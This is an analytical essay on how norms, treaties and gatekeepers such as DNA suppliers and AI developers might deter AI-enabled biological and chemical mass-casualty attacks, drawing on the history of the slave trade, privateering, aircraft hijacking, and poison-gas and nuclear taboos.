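# Norms and Prohibitions in Deterring AI-Enabled Mass-Casualty Attacks

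## What norms and prohibitions are, and whom each can reach

Almost every government has agreed by treaty not to have biological or chemical weapons. But treaties are agreements between governments, and many security researchers now worry about an attacker who may be a single person, in any country, working for no government. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to this worry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and they can lower the expertise an attacker needs by combining and explaining information scattered across the internet. Some large AI companies have released models with stronger safeguards after failing to rule out that the models could give a novice meaningful help. How much all this adds to the total danger is still very uncertain, according to the same report.

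Mass-casualty misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to kill or injure many people. Here it mostly means attacks using disease or poison, though research on mass shootings is also relevant. Laws forbid such attacks nearly everywhere, but punishing attackers requires finding them, and someone who expects to die in the attack or stay anonymous may give little thought to a prison sentence. Norms are of interest because these moral and professional standards might hold such a person back, or make others refuse to help, when law enforcement comes too late or not at all.

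### The terms

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Norms concern what people ought to do, so breaking one brings disapproval. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is only a habit, because nobody thinks worse of someone who would rather get wet. A norm applies to people as members of a group, such as a profession, a nation or a church, and has less influence on someone who has left or never belonged.

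A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable or disgusting, whatever they might gain. Under a full taboo, they don't even consider the option. The best-known example is the taboo against using nuclear weapons. At least some American officials once thought battlefield nuclear strikes were a plausible option in a limited war. Nina Tannenwald writes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that widespread revulsion has since made such strikes practically unthinkable as policy.

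A prohibition is a formal ban in a treaty or national law, with or without a means of enforcing it. Norms and prohibitions often cover the same act, but either can exist alone. Scientists may refuse to do research that no law forbids, and a ban may remain law for decades without anyone feeling a duty to obey it. A state outside a treaty is a non-signatory, and the term can also describe a company or person that has not accepted a voluntary commitment.

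Deterrence is narrower than norms or prohibitions and means discouraging an act by changing what the actor expects to come of it. Deterrence by punishment relies on the prospect of capture and a penalty, as with a bank's cameras, while deterrence by denial relies on the prospect of failure, as with its time-locked safe. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in an essay for Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that defences against biological attack are generally weak, so a policy of persuading enemies they would fail might tempt states and terrorist groups to try. Her objection concerns defences against an attack already under way. Denial can also mean keeping materials and knowledge out of an attacker's hands, and that approach may fare better.

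Normative restraint differs from both kinds of deterrence. A person who refrains from an act because they believe it is wrong does so without weighing the risk of punishment or failure.

### Four legal instruments

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is the oldest of the four. Its parties accept a ban on using poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, and they agree to be bound only "as between themselves" (ICRC, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, 1925). It therefore binds member states only towards one another. No clause concerns private persons or anything that happens in peacetime.

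The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also covers development, production and stockpiling. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, states' main promises are never to acquire such weapons, to help nobody else acquire them, and to take any national measures needed to prohibit and prevent all this. The Convention reaches people acting on their own initiative only through those national measures, and it has no inspectors to check that a state has taken any.

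The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets out the same duty in more detail. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to forbid "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) to do anything the treaty forbids to states. Each state must pass penal laws to do this and extend them to its own nationals abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, has shown governments how a model law turns the states' promise into a prohibition that begins "No person shall".

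Neither convention binds a state that stays outside it, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) binds every UN member. The Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace, which let it impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, according to a legal briefing from the London policy institute Chatham House. Christer Ahlström writes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that private actors had no place on the international agenda for controlling these weapons before the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though the Aum Shinrikyo sect had attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995.

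Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority, which includes a lone attacker. But it imposes duties only on governments. They must give such actors no support, control related materials, and adopt and enforce laws that forbid private persons to make, acquire, possess or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. Someone who builds such a weapon in a country without these laws therefore does not violate the resolution. The resolution sets no penalty for governments that fail to legislate, though the Security Council set up a committee to examine governments' reports and left open the possibility of further decisions.

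The resolution's controls on materials are also limited. Its definition includes materials, equipment and technology already covered by treaties or national control lists, and it is far from clear that a chatbot's advice falls under either. Deterring private persons therefore depends on national law, which works only if the legislature has passed it, the police notice in time and the offender cares about the consequences.

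### How a norm spreads and what gives it force

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, promote the norm. For example, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutrals, which led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If the advocates win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly because the remaining states feel pressure to conform. In the last stage, people follow the norm out of habit and stop arguing about it.

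Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states accept it. The campaign for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, and some forty-eight countries followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines had the support of 60 states by May 1997, again about a third, and of 124 by that December. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has yet explained why tipping happens or when to expect it. Many norms never tip; temperance campaigners, many of whom also fought slavery or demanded the vote, failed to make temperance a worldwide norm. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) rejects the idea of a final stage in which a norm has settled into habit, arguing that norms remain open to dispute even when everyone formally accepts them.

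Finnemore and Sikkink's theory is about states, and applying it to private persons takes some care. A tipping point means little among would-be mass killers. Nearly everybody already agrees that mass murder is wrong, and the danger comes from the few whom that agreement doesn't influence, or who want to break the norm because others value it. Stronger agreement among everyone else may not affect them. The theory fits much better where a limited number of actors know each other and have reputations to lose, as laboratories, scientific journals, DNA manufacturers and AI companies do. A norm cascade is quite possible among them, but so is the problem of what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, those without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. A single supplier who sells to anyone might be critical in this sense, however many competitors have reformed.

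No police force enforces norms, and the sanctions for breaking them are mostly social. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that states follow norms because they want to seem legitimate and to belong, and because their leaders want others to think well of them and to think well of themselves. The motives of belonging and esteem come from research on individuals. In some experiments, people will state something plainly false to avoid contradicting their group. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom Finnemore and Sikkink quote, traces part of a norm's strength to the embarrassment, anxiety, guilt and shame that a person feels at the prospect of breaking it, so the penalty comes before the act and without any witness. Professional training can instil the same feelings deliberately, as when medical schools teach doctors to value life above everything else.

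These pressures work on people who care what the group thinks, and they can encourage harm as well as prevent it. People who promote a norm think it is good; slaveholders, and many others who owned no slaves, thought slavery proper. In a closed sect that honours killing, shame and the wish to belong can push a hesitant member to kill.

### Three routes to prevention

A norm could stop an attack by influencing any of three parties. The would-be attacker may never begin, because they think the act is wrong or fear disgrace. Someone who knows the attacker, such as a parent, colleague or online acquaintance, may raise the alarm because they think it would be wrong to stay silent. A gatekeeper may refuse to help. Gatekeepers are people or firms that control something the attack needs, such as materials, knowledge, publication or access to an AI model.

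Conscience takes the fewest resources of these and is the only one that works when nobody is watching, but it is weakest in people who have already decided to kill. A friend or relative can give a warning only if the attacker lets something slip, and only if they know whom to tell and expect a sensible response. A warning that works also raises the odds of capture, which strengthens deterrence by punishment. Gatekeepers can stop an attacker who has neither conscience nor friends, but they have trouble recognizing one. Most of what they supply is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so an order for medical research may look the same as one meant for harm. A refusal also achieves little if another supplier fills the order. When an AI system refuses, the value of the refusal depends on uplift, which is how much the system would add to what the person could do with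 other sources.

Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, also writing in Paxton's collection, favor concentrating on the third route. They argue that states respond to incentives, whereas private attackers often lack ordinary political or economic aims and may be driven by an apocalyptic vision, so the most effective strategy is to limit what such people can do. Their account of motives is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why a gatekeeper would go to the trouble and expense of refusing. Where no law requires refusal, the reason is often a norm. There is historical evidence on all three routes. Slave traders and hijackers are cases of whether offenders themselves give way, therapists and chatbot companies of who speaks up, and DNA sellers and AI developers of who refuses.

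### Kinds of offender

A scientist in a secret state weapons programme works for a government that is breaking the treaties that bind it. Colleagues are complicit and the state makes the purchases, so outside gatekeepers see little. Resolution 1540 does not cover the scientist either if the state's authority counts as lawful, because it defines non-state actors as those not acting under a state's lawful authority. That leaves professional conscience, and secrecy, a salary and appeals to patriotism all work against it.

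An insider has legitimate access to a laboratory or company and uses it against the employer's purposes. Most gatekeepers have already approved this person, so coworkers are the most likely to notice. An organised group such as Aum Shinrikyo can pool money and skills and give its members its own morality, but every extra member is also someone who might talk. A lone individual has no accomplices who might lose their nerve, but usually has little expertise. This person depends on gatekeepers the most, and has the most to gain if an AI system will do the work that colleagues would otherwise do.

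*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes much debate among experts over how seriously to take the bioterrorist who acts alone. An article in TIME argues that companies and researchers have focused on a lone attacker with a virus and neglected states, terrorist groups and chemical weapons. Events in 2026 gave that criticism some support. The AI company Anthropic described attempts at biological misuse of its Claude models in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the document, saw state-sponsored weapons developers at work, The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. There are also lone suspects with simpler means. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), a study by the International Centre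 for Counter-Terrorism, opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026. Police suspected the teenager of planning a school attack out of extremist conviction and alleged that AI may have played a part in the planning. They have released few details, and it is not clear from the allegation whether AI made any difference.

### Telling the work of norms from the work of laws

Laws and norms against these weapons have developed together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The governments that drafted the Geneva Protocol justified it by the existing norm, writing that the "general opinion of the civilized world" had already condemned gas. Laws in turn strengthen norms. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that writing a norm into formal rules settles what counts as a breach and lets those who uphold the rule act together against whoever breaks it. Their example is the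 near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. A law can also protect companies that follow the norm. A firm that turns away a doubtful customer on principle may lose the sale to a less scrupulous rival, and a statute that binds them both removes that disadvantage.

Statutes also depend on norms. Police will hear of few plots unless people think it right to report them, and a firm's staff will put minimal effort into a screening rule they regard as a nuisance.

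Researchers cannot easily measure how much norms and legal prohibitions each deter attacks, because an attack that never happened leaves no record of the reason. Private biological attacks have been rare, but moral revulsion, fear of prison or the difficulty of the task could each explain that. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the justifications that actors give. They treat changes in behaviour separately, because behaviour is what the norm is supposed to explain. When the United States explained why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea, for example, it revealed that it recognised the emerging norm against them. But such a justification shows only that the norm exists. Testing whether it prevented anything requires cases in which the norm changed while the law did not, or the reverse. AI may now be providing a harsher test by making attacks easier while norms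 and laws stay the same.

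## Piracy, the slave trade and hijacking: norms against private offenders, 1807 to the 1970s

Some older campaigns against private offenders come close to that kind of test, because opinion, law and enforcement changed at different times. The political scientist Ethan Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, compared several of them, including those against piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and aircraft hijacking, to explain why some worldwide bans on private conduct nearly eliminate what they forbid and others fail. He defines a global prohibition regime as one that forbids an activity under both international law and the criminal law of individual states, so it applies to private people as well as governments.

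### Why some bans succeed

Nadelmann argues that most of these regimes develop in four or five stages. At first most societies accept the activity in certain circumstances, and states are often its main sponsors. Lawyers, religious groups and other campaigners then redefine it as an evil and later press every state to outlaw it and sign conventions against it. In the fourth stage, police and courts act against it across much of the world. Only some regimes reach a fifth stage, in which the activity survives "only on a small scale and in obscure locations".

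Whether a regime gets that far depends mainly on the crime itself. Nadelmann argues that a ban is hard to enforce when the crime needs only cheap, common resources and no special skill, when offenders can hide it easily, when nobody is likely to report it, and when many customers want what it supplies and won't accept a substitute. Drug trafficking meets all four conditions, and neither buyer nor seller calls the police because both want the sale. Piracy meets few of them, since a pirate needs a ship, a crew able to fight and a harbour where someone will buy the cargo, and the victims readily complain. Nadelmann adds that new technology can make a crime easier or harder to police.

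States were deeply involved in early piracy. In wartime, they licensed private captains, called privateers, to seize enemy merchant ships. A captain who did this without a licence was a pirate, and many privateers kept raiding after the war ended. Over the eighteenth century, the naval powers largely stopped sheltering pirates and hunted them instead. Any state could legally seize and try a pirate of any nationality, which helped. Opponents of the slave trade later wanted the same power over slave ships.

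The five stages are a pattern in past cases, and governments have relaxed or reversed some bans. Caulkins (2025) surveys examples in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*. Bans also do not spread on moral merit alone. Nadelmann observes that successful regimes usually mirror the criminal laws of the dominant states, and *Policing the Globe*, his later book with Peter Andreas, argues that Western powers exported their own definitions of crime for political and economic gain as well as from conviction.

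### The slave trade

According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but almost nobody campaigned against it before the early 1780s. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Asterisk's interview with a historian of abolition, discusses people who learned about the trade, felt horror and did nothing. The historian stresses the gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it.

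Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, did much to close that gap. They saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish the nation, so they were willing to pay to end it. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Committed abolitionists never had a majority in Parliament, and before 1806 they could count on only about thirty members of the House of Commons. They won in 1807 partly because the ruling elite wanted to look responsive to the public, and abolition threatened its power less than electoral reform did. After 1832 Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate, enough to decide close elections, so governments of both parties found it safer to keep up the campaign.

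British ships had carried 52 percent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, so the ban of 1807 removed the largest carrier. Parliament made slave importing punishable by fourteen years' transportation in 1811 and declared slave trading to be piracy in 1824. British opinion had changed along with the law, but some British subjects went on trading under foreign flags, and British ports went on fitting out slave ships. From 1811 to 1850 traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade, only about a third fewer than the 771,000 they had landed in the 1790s.

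The flag mattered because a British warship had no right in peacetime to search a foreign merchant ship. Britain spent decades negotiating treaties that gave each side's navy a right to search the other's ships. It also wanted joint courts to try the crews, and the power to condemn a vessel obviously equipped for slaving even when it had no captives aboard. Slavers switched to whichever flag was still safe, often the American one. The navy kept fewer than ten ships on the West African patrol before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. At the peak, anti-slavery patrols took up over 14 percent of the fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which puts the total at some 1,600 ships captured and 150,000 people freed. Yet by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year. Britain contributed to the rise in 1846 by repealing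 the duties that had protected its own colonies' sugar from foreign competition, which led Brazil and Cuba to buy more slaves to grow more sugar. Strong demand had defeated the patrols, as one would expect from Nadelmann's conditions.

The slave trade collapsed when the buyers' governments closed their ports. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and sent parties ashore. Within months Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. France had freed its colonial slaves in 1848, during a revolution at home and without being forced.

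Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all this cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and about 5,000 lives, most of them lost to disease. The navy, the courts and the diplomats account for only 0.05 percent of national income a year. Britons lost much more by giving up the slave trade and its supplies (0.55 percent) and by exporting less to the British West Indies (0.54 percent). The estimate therefore depends on how much of this business Britain would otherwise have kept, which nobody can know exactly. A supplier thinking of refusing customers on principle might likewise lose more in sales than it spends on enforcement.

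Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80 percent of the reduction in the slave trade and independent French and American decisions with the rest. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) gives more weight to persuasion, describing a growing international consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a "crime against humanity", and a network of treaties to enforce that view, by arms if necessary. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against a heroic account of this history and advises liberals to use force sparingly. The most reasonable conclusion is that Britain would never have used force without public opinion against the trade, since no British interest required it, and that opinion alone did not stop Brazil and Cuba from buying slaves. The norm did little to restrain the slavers themselves, but it persuaded British voters, who pushed a government that could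 put pressure on the states controlling the market.

### Privateering and a state that did not sign

Sometimes, though, a norm restrains a party that has refused to accept it formally. In 1856 the European powers agreed in the Paris Declaration that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished", in the text kept by the ICRC, and invited other states to join. Virtually all did, but the United States stayed out. It had no great navy and expected to rely on armed merchant ships in a war. According to a treaty note on the Swedish legal site Lagen.nu, it offered to give up privateering only if all private property at sea became safe from capture, and some of the powers would not accept that.

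Five years later its interests reversed when the Southern states seceded and began licensing privateers, and the federal government tried to join the Declaration. The British foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, would agree only if joining had no bearing on the Civil War, because he didn't want to have to decide whether Southern privateers were pirates. The attempt failed over this condition (The Spectator, 1919), but the federal government announced that it would respect the Declaration's principles during the war anyway.

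It did so again in 1898, in its war with Spain, which had not signed either. In *Proclamation 413*, President William McKinley promised not to resort to privateering, a policy he called "in harmony with the present views of nations". But American officials were careful to keep the right to use privateers. According to a diplomatic letter of that year, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the country could waive the right without binding itself for the future. Scott Wagner notes that a front-page headline on 25 April read "Spain to Use Privateers", but neither side commissioned any. The United States formally gave up the right only when it ratified the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, under President Kennedy. Michael Crawford points out that nobody remarked on the change at the time.

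So the United States followed the rule against privateering in two wars, though no treaty required it to. McKinley's explanation is the kind of evidence Finnemore and Sikkink look for, since he appealed to what other nations thought proper. But abstaining also suited Washington both times, because the South stood to gain more from privateers in 1861 and the United States had a modern navy by 1898. The case shows that a norm can lead a state to follow a treaty rule it hasn't accepted when breaking the rule would gain it little.

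Outsiders behave differently when they can profit from other people's restraint. Using documented cases of cross-border bribery, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) studied the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which obliges its members to criminalise the bribing of foreign officials. They found that firms from countries outside the convention bribed more after its members enforced it, taking advantage of competitors who could no longer do so. Slavers under an American flag had profited in a similar way. A company that stays out of a voluntary safety commitment may well follow the common standard anyway, to protect its reputation, if its customers don't care about the commitment. But if customers turn to it because it asks no questions, each rival that signs makes staying out more profitable.

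Privateering was also easier to abolish than most private offences, because a privateer by definition needed a government's licence. A few dozen governments could end the practice by no longer issuing licences, without having to persuade sea captains.

### Aircraft hijacking

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) compiles records of 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003. Until the mid-1960s there were never more than ten attempts in a year. In 1968 there were 35, of which 20 began at US airports. Attempts on flights from the United States peaked at 39 in 1969, and those on flights from other countries peaked at 64 in 1970. Both then fell sharply, with only two attempts on US flights in 1973 and a low of 14 on flights from other countries in 1975.

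Many of the hijackers wanted to get to Cuba, which did not treat hijacking as a crime until October 1970. To avoid casualties, standing US policy was not to resist hijackers physically. Others wanted money, such as the man using the name D. B. Cooper who extorted $200,000 in November 1971 and parachuted out of an airliner. Nobody ever found him, and his admirers made him a folk legend, so public disapproval of hijacking was far from universal.

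Governments responded to hijacking with several measures between 1970 and 1973. Cuba criminalised it in October 1970. In January 1972 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered tighter screening of passengers and baggage, letting airlines choose among methods. US airports introduced metal detectors on 5 January 1973. On 3 February the United States and Cuba signed an agreement, brokered by Sweden, in which each promised to return hijackers or try them. Two days later the FAA required police officers at every passenger checkpoint.

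States were also negotiating treaties against hijacking in these years. The Hague Convention of 1970 required its parties to make hijacking a serious crime and to prosecute suspects or hand them over to another state. It came into force in October 1971, but hijackings for ransom in the United States peaked in 1972. Cuba, the destination that mattered most to Americans, did not join until decades later, so the United States made a separate agreement with it. Dugan and colleagues did not include the treaties in their model, so their results cannot show what the treaties contributed.

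For 826 hijacking attempts between 1947 and 1985, they counted the days until the next attempt. They then used a survival model, a statistical method for studying how soon an event happens, to estimate how each policy changed the rate of new attempts. The model allowed for the hijacker's purpose, the year, and recent successes, which seemed to encourage imitators. It treated the three measures of early 1973 as one because they came within a month of each other. The table converts the model's coefficients into percentages.

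| Hijackings | Attempts | Change in rate after the early-1973 measures | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | Yes |
| From US airports | 265 | −80% | Yes |
| From other countries | 556 | −48% | Yes |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | Yes |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |

Cuba's 1970 law also reduced the frequency of attempts to divert flights there by about a third, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86 to 50 percent. The screening order of January 1972 did not reduce hijackings from US airports. Dugan and colleagues suggest that hijackers may have noticed metal detectors and a public law more readily than a change in airline procedure.

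Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones, which they define as hijackings that use force or threats to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal. This finding matters a great deal for mass-casualty attacks, but they call the evidence of a difference between the two groups weak. Their test gave a z-score of 0.78, where about 2 is the usual threshold. The estimate for terrorist hijackings is still a fall of nearly half, and with only 123 cases, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a small rise. The study cannot establish that political hijackers were harder to deter, but there are good reasons to suspect it. A group may count publicity as success even when its members die or go to prison. The study uses the FAA's definition of success, under which the attacks of 11 September 2001 would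 count as failed hijackings.

Other research supports the importance of the checkpoints. The economist William Landes, as summarised by Dugan and colleagues, estimated that without mandatory screening, and with hijackers no likelier to be caught than in 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976 in addition to the eleven that took place. Minor (1975), in *Skyjacking Crime Control Models*, found no major deterrent effect before 1973 and a preventive effect afterwards. The gain therefore came from denial, since people with weapons could no longer easily board.

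The added effect of the Cuban agreement is harder to judge. Cuba renounced it in 1976 after the bombing of a Cuban airliner, while the metal detectors stayed. Hijackings from US airports rose again to 20 in 1980, which suggests the agreement had mattered, though many hijackers that year were recent Cuban refugees who wanted to go home.

Hijacking was a good target for suppression under Nadelmann's conditions. Hijackers could not hide the crime, and crews reported it at once. Its one advantage for the offender was that it took little skill or money, and the checkpoint removed much of that advantage. Every would-be hijacker also had to pass through a boarding gate, where an airline could stop people without knowing their motives.

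### What the conditions predict for an AI-assisted biological attack

The lack of consumer demand is the most favourable condition for a norm against AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks. Mass murder has no market like those for drugs or slave-grown sugar, so there is no profit to draw in new offenders when the police arrest one. Nearly every society also condemns mass murder already, so the change in moral opinion that took British abolitionists decades is largely complete.

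The need for skill and resources has also protected against mass-casualty attacks, but less securely. If AI systems give novices real help, they remove some of the difficulty that has kept such attacks rare. Nadelmann thought this kind of technological change could alter how easily a crime can be policed, and here it would favour the offender.

British courts could condemn a ship fitted out for slaving before it had taken on any captives, because its equipment was evidence of its purpose. A biological attacker's preparations are harder to recognise, because much of what they require is dual-use and also found in ordinary laboratories. There is also no victim to complain at that stage. Hospitals would report the victims of an attack, but only after the harm had begun, so any earlier warning has to come from an acquaintance or a supplier.

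Under these conditions, we should expect private biological attacks to stay very rare and police to struggle to stop the few that people attempt. A change in norms could still matter among suppliers and AI developers. They already agree that such an attack would be monstrous, much as eighteenth-century Britons agreed about slavery, but they differ in whether they feel obliged to help prevent one when they would lose sales and the customer is probably innocent.

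### The case against the analogy

A prohibition can reach Nadelmann's fifth stage while some offenses continue. The fall in American hijackings from 39 in 1969 to two in 1973 was a success, and abolition succeeded even though a few slavers evaded the patrols. But an attack with a contagious disease might spread far beyond its first victims, so a regime that stopped nearly every attempt could still fail disastrously.

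Frequent crimes also let governments learn from their mistakes. When the screening rules of 1972 did not reduce hijackings, the authorities could see this within months and tried something stronger. Britain could see from decades of captured ships and rising slave exports that its patrols were not enough. A government trying to prevent an event that may never have happened gets no such feedback, so it can't easily tell a good safeguard from a useless one.

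The offenders also differ. Slavers wanted money, and many hijackers wanted a ransom or a way to Cuba, so governments could discourage them by taking away the reward, for example by closing a market. That does not deter someone whose aim is to kill.

These objections apply most strongly to forecasts of how many attacks norms or laws will prevent. They weaken the case for checkpoints like airport screening less, because a checkpoint doesn't depend on the offender's motive as a threat of prison does. But it does depend on there being few ways around it, and nobody has shown that the routes to a biological attack are as limited as the ways onto an airliner. Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter, because Dugan and colleagues could not tell from 123 terrorist hijackings whether those offenders responded to the new measures, and there have been far fewer private biological attackers.

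## Poison gas and nuclear weapons: how weapons taboos formed and weakened, 1899 to today

Airport checkpoints worked because a hijacker had to get past somebody else. A government that already owns poison gas or nuclear warheads faces no such obstacle, so its restraint in war depends mostly on its own calculations and beliefs. Researchers have argued for decades over whether fear of retaliation or moral revulsion kept gas off most battlefields after 1918 and has kept nuclear weapons unused since 1945. The answer matters for deterring private attackers, because nobody can threaten to retaliate in kind against a person who has no army, cities or territory.

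### The Hague declaration and the First World War

In July 1899, delegates to a peace conference at The Hague agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread suffocating or harmful gas. No army had such a shell, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter much, according to Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald's 1996 chapter *Norms and Deterrence*. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying as soon as a state outside it joined either side. It provided for no inspections or penalties. Britain joined only in 1907, according to the UK Foreign Office (1907), and the United States never did.

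In April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into the opposing trenches. The 1899 Hague declaration mentioned only projectiles, so Germany could claim to have kept to its wording. German officials also argued that gas was no crueller than shattering soldiers with artillery. Britain and France replied with gas of their own, and the main armies were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. The declaration stopped binding any of the belligerents in 1917, when the United States, which had not signed it, entered the war and triggered its lapse clause.

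The usual estimates for the First World War are about 1.3 million gas casualties, including about 90,000 deaths. More than half of those deaths were Russian, and the Russian records are poor. Even if the estimate is right, gas caused about one percent of the war's military deaths. Artillery killed far more people, but no movement to abolish it followed.

The 1899 declaration had failed completely as a restraint, but it helped diplomats after the war. Price and Tannenwald argue that governments could agree to new bans on gas in the 1920s because they saw themselves as merely repeating an old one, and that agreement would have been unlikely without the declaration.

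### The Geneva Protocol

The other source of the new bans was the gas lobby. After the war, chemical manufacturers in Britain and the United States wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive budget cuts. Both greatly exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks, and opponents of gas repeated their stories. The campaign backfired, because the frightened public wanted gas outlawed. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding it only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored the advice and pushed through an absolute ban. That treaty never came into force, but negotiators at Geneva took over its clause on gas in 1925.

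The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas and bacteriological weapons, so governments were still free to develop, make and store them. It created no body to investigate complaints or punish offenders. Many states, including Britain and France, joined on the condition that they could respond to a gas attack with gas, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed it in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

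American senators who opposed ratifying the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s defended gas as humane. Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would oblige American soldiers to stab or blow up their enemies "instead of blinding them for an hour or so". Price and Tannenwald use this argument to measure how opinion has changed. Neither Italy, which used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, nor Iraq, which used it against Iran in the 1980s, claimed that gas was merciful. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, when it said it supported the general rule against gas but had a right to defend its territory.

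### Why armies did not use gas in the Second World War

Price argues that people created the chemical weapons taboo, partly by accident, out of a ban that few took seriously, a propaganda campaign that misfired, and a belief that civilised nations do not use such weapons against each other. In his view, the taboo did not follow from the nature of the weapon. Historians of the Second World War usually give more practical reasons for the absence of gas from its main battlefields, though they do not dismiss the norm altogether.

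Fear of retaliation is the strongest of these reasons. Germany and the Allies both held large stocks of gas and warned each other that they would reply in kind. Hermann Ochsner, a German general responsible for chemical warfare, later wrote that Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because the Allies might use gas on Germany itself. Price and Tannenwald do not deny that such fears played a role, but they ask why gas inspired a special fear when firebombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships, which also invited retaliation in kind, went ahead. They answer that statesmen had spent twenty years treating the use of gas as an important threshold.

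Some historians argue instead that gas was not worth using because it depends on the weather, burdens the army that carries it, and does less harm to troops with masks. Soldiers never agreed on this. Price and Tannenwald point to Dunkirk, the Normandy landings and the Pacific islands, where Japanese troops were dug into caves and tunnels, as places where planners recognised that gas would have been very effective.

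Armies were also unprepared for gas warfare, which explains a good deal of the restraint early in the Second World War. Price's best argument is that officers had neglected gas between the wars partly because law and public opinion were against it. Much of the norm's effect therefore came before anyone had to decide whether to use gas, because even commanders with no moral objection lacked the trained troops and supplies.

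Wars in which the enemy could not retaliate in kind let us separate the explanations. The United States had no reason to fear Japanese gas, yet it did not use its own in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald add the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. They also include Vietnam, a weaker case because American forces used large amounts of tear gas there.

By contrast, Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China and Iraq against Iran, all on opponents with little or no ability to answer with gas, as a deterrence theorist would expect. Price reads the same events as evidence that the taboo protected only "civilised" peoples. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not count as civilised, and Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics in 1988 that they were living on a "civilized continent". The cases fit both readings. Nazi Germany did not use gas on the battlefield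 but murdered millions with it in its camps, because a rule about how armies fight each other did not protect people whom the regime did not regard as fellow human beings.

Retaliation probably did most of the work between Germany and the Allies, and the norm explains the Pacific better than deterrence does.

### The nuclear taboo

There was no taboo against nuclear weapons at first. Most American planners in 1945 saw the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a more efficient way to continue the firebombing of Japanese cities. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to drop as many as he had ready. In an August 1945 poll, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings.

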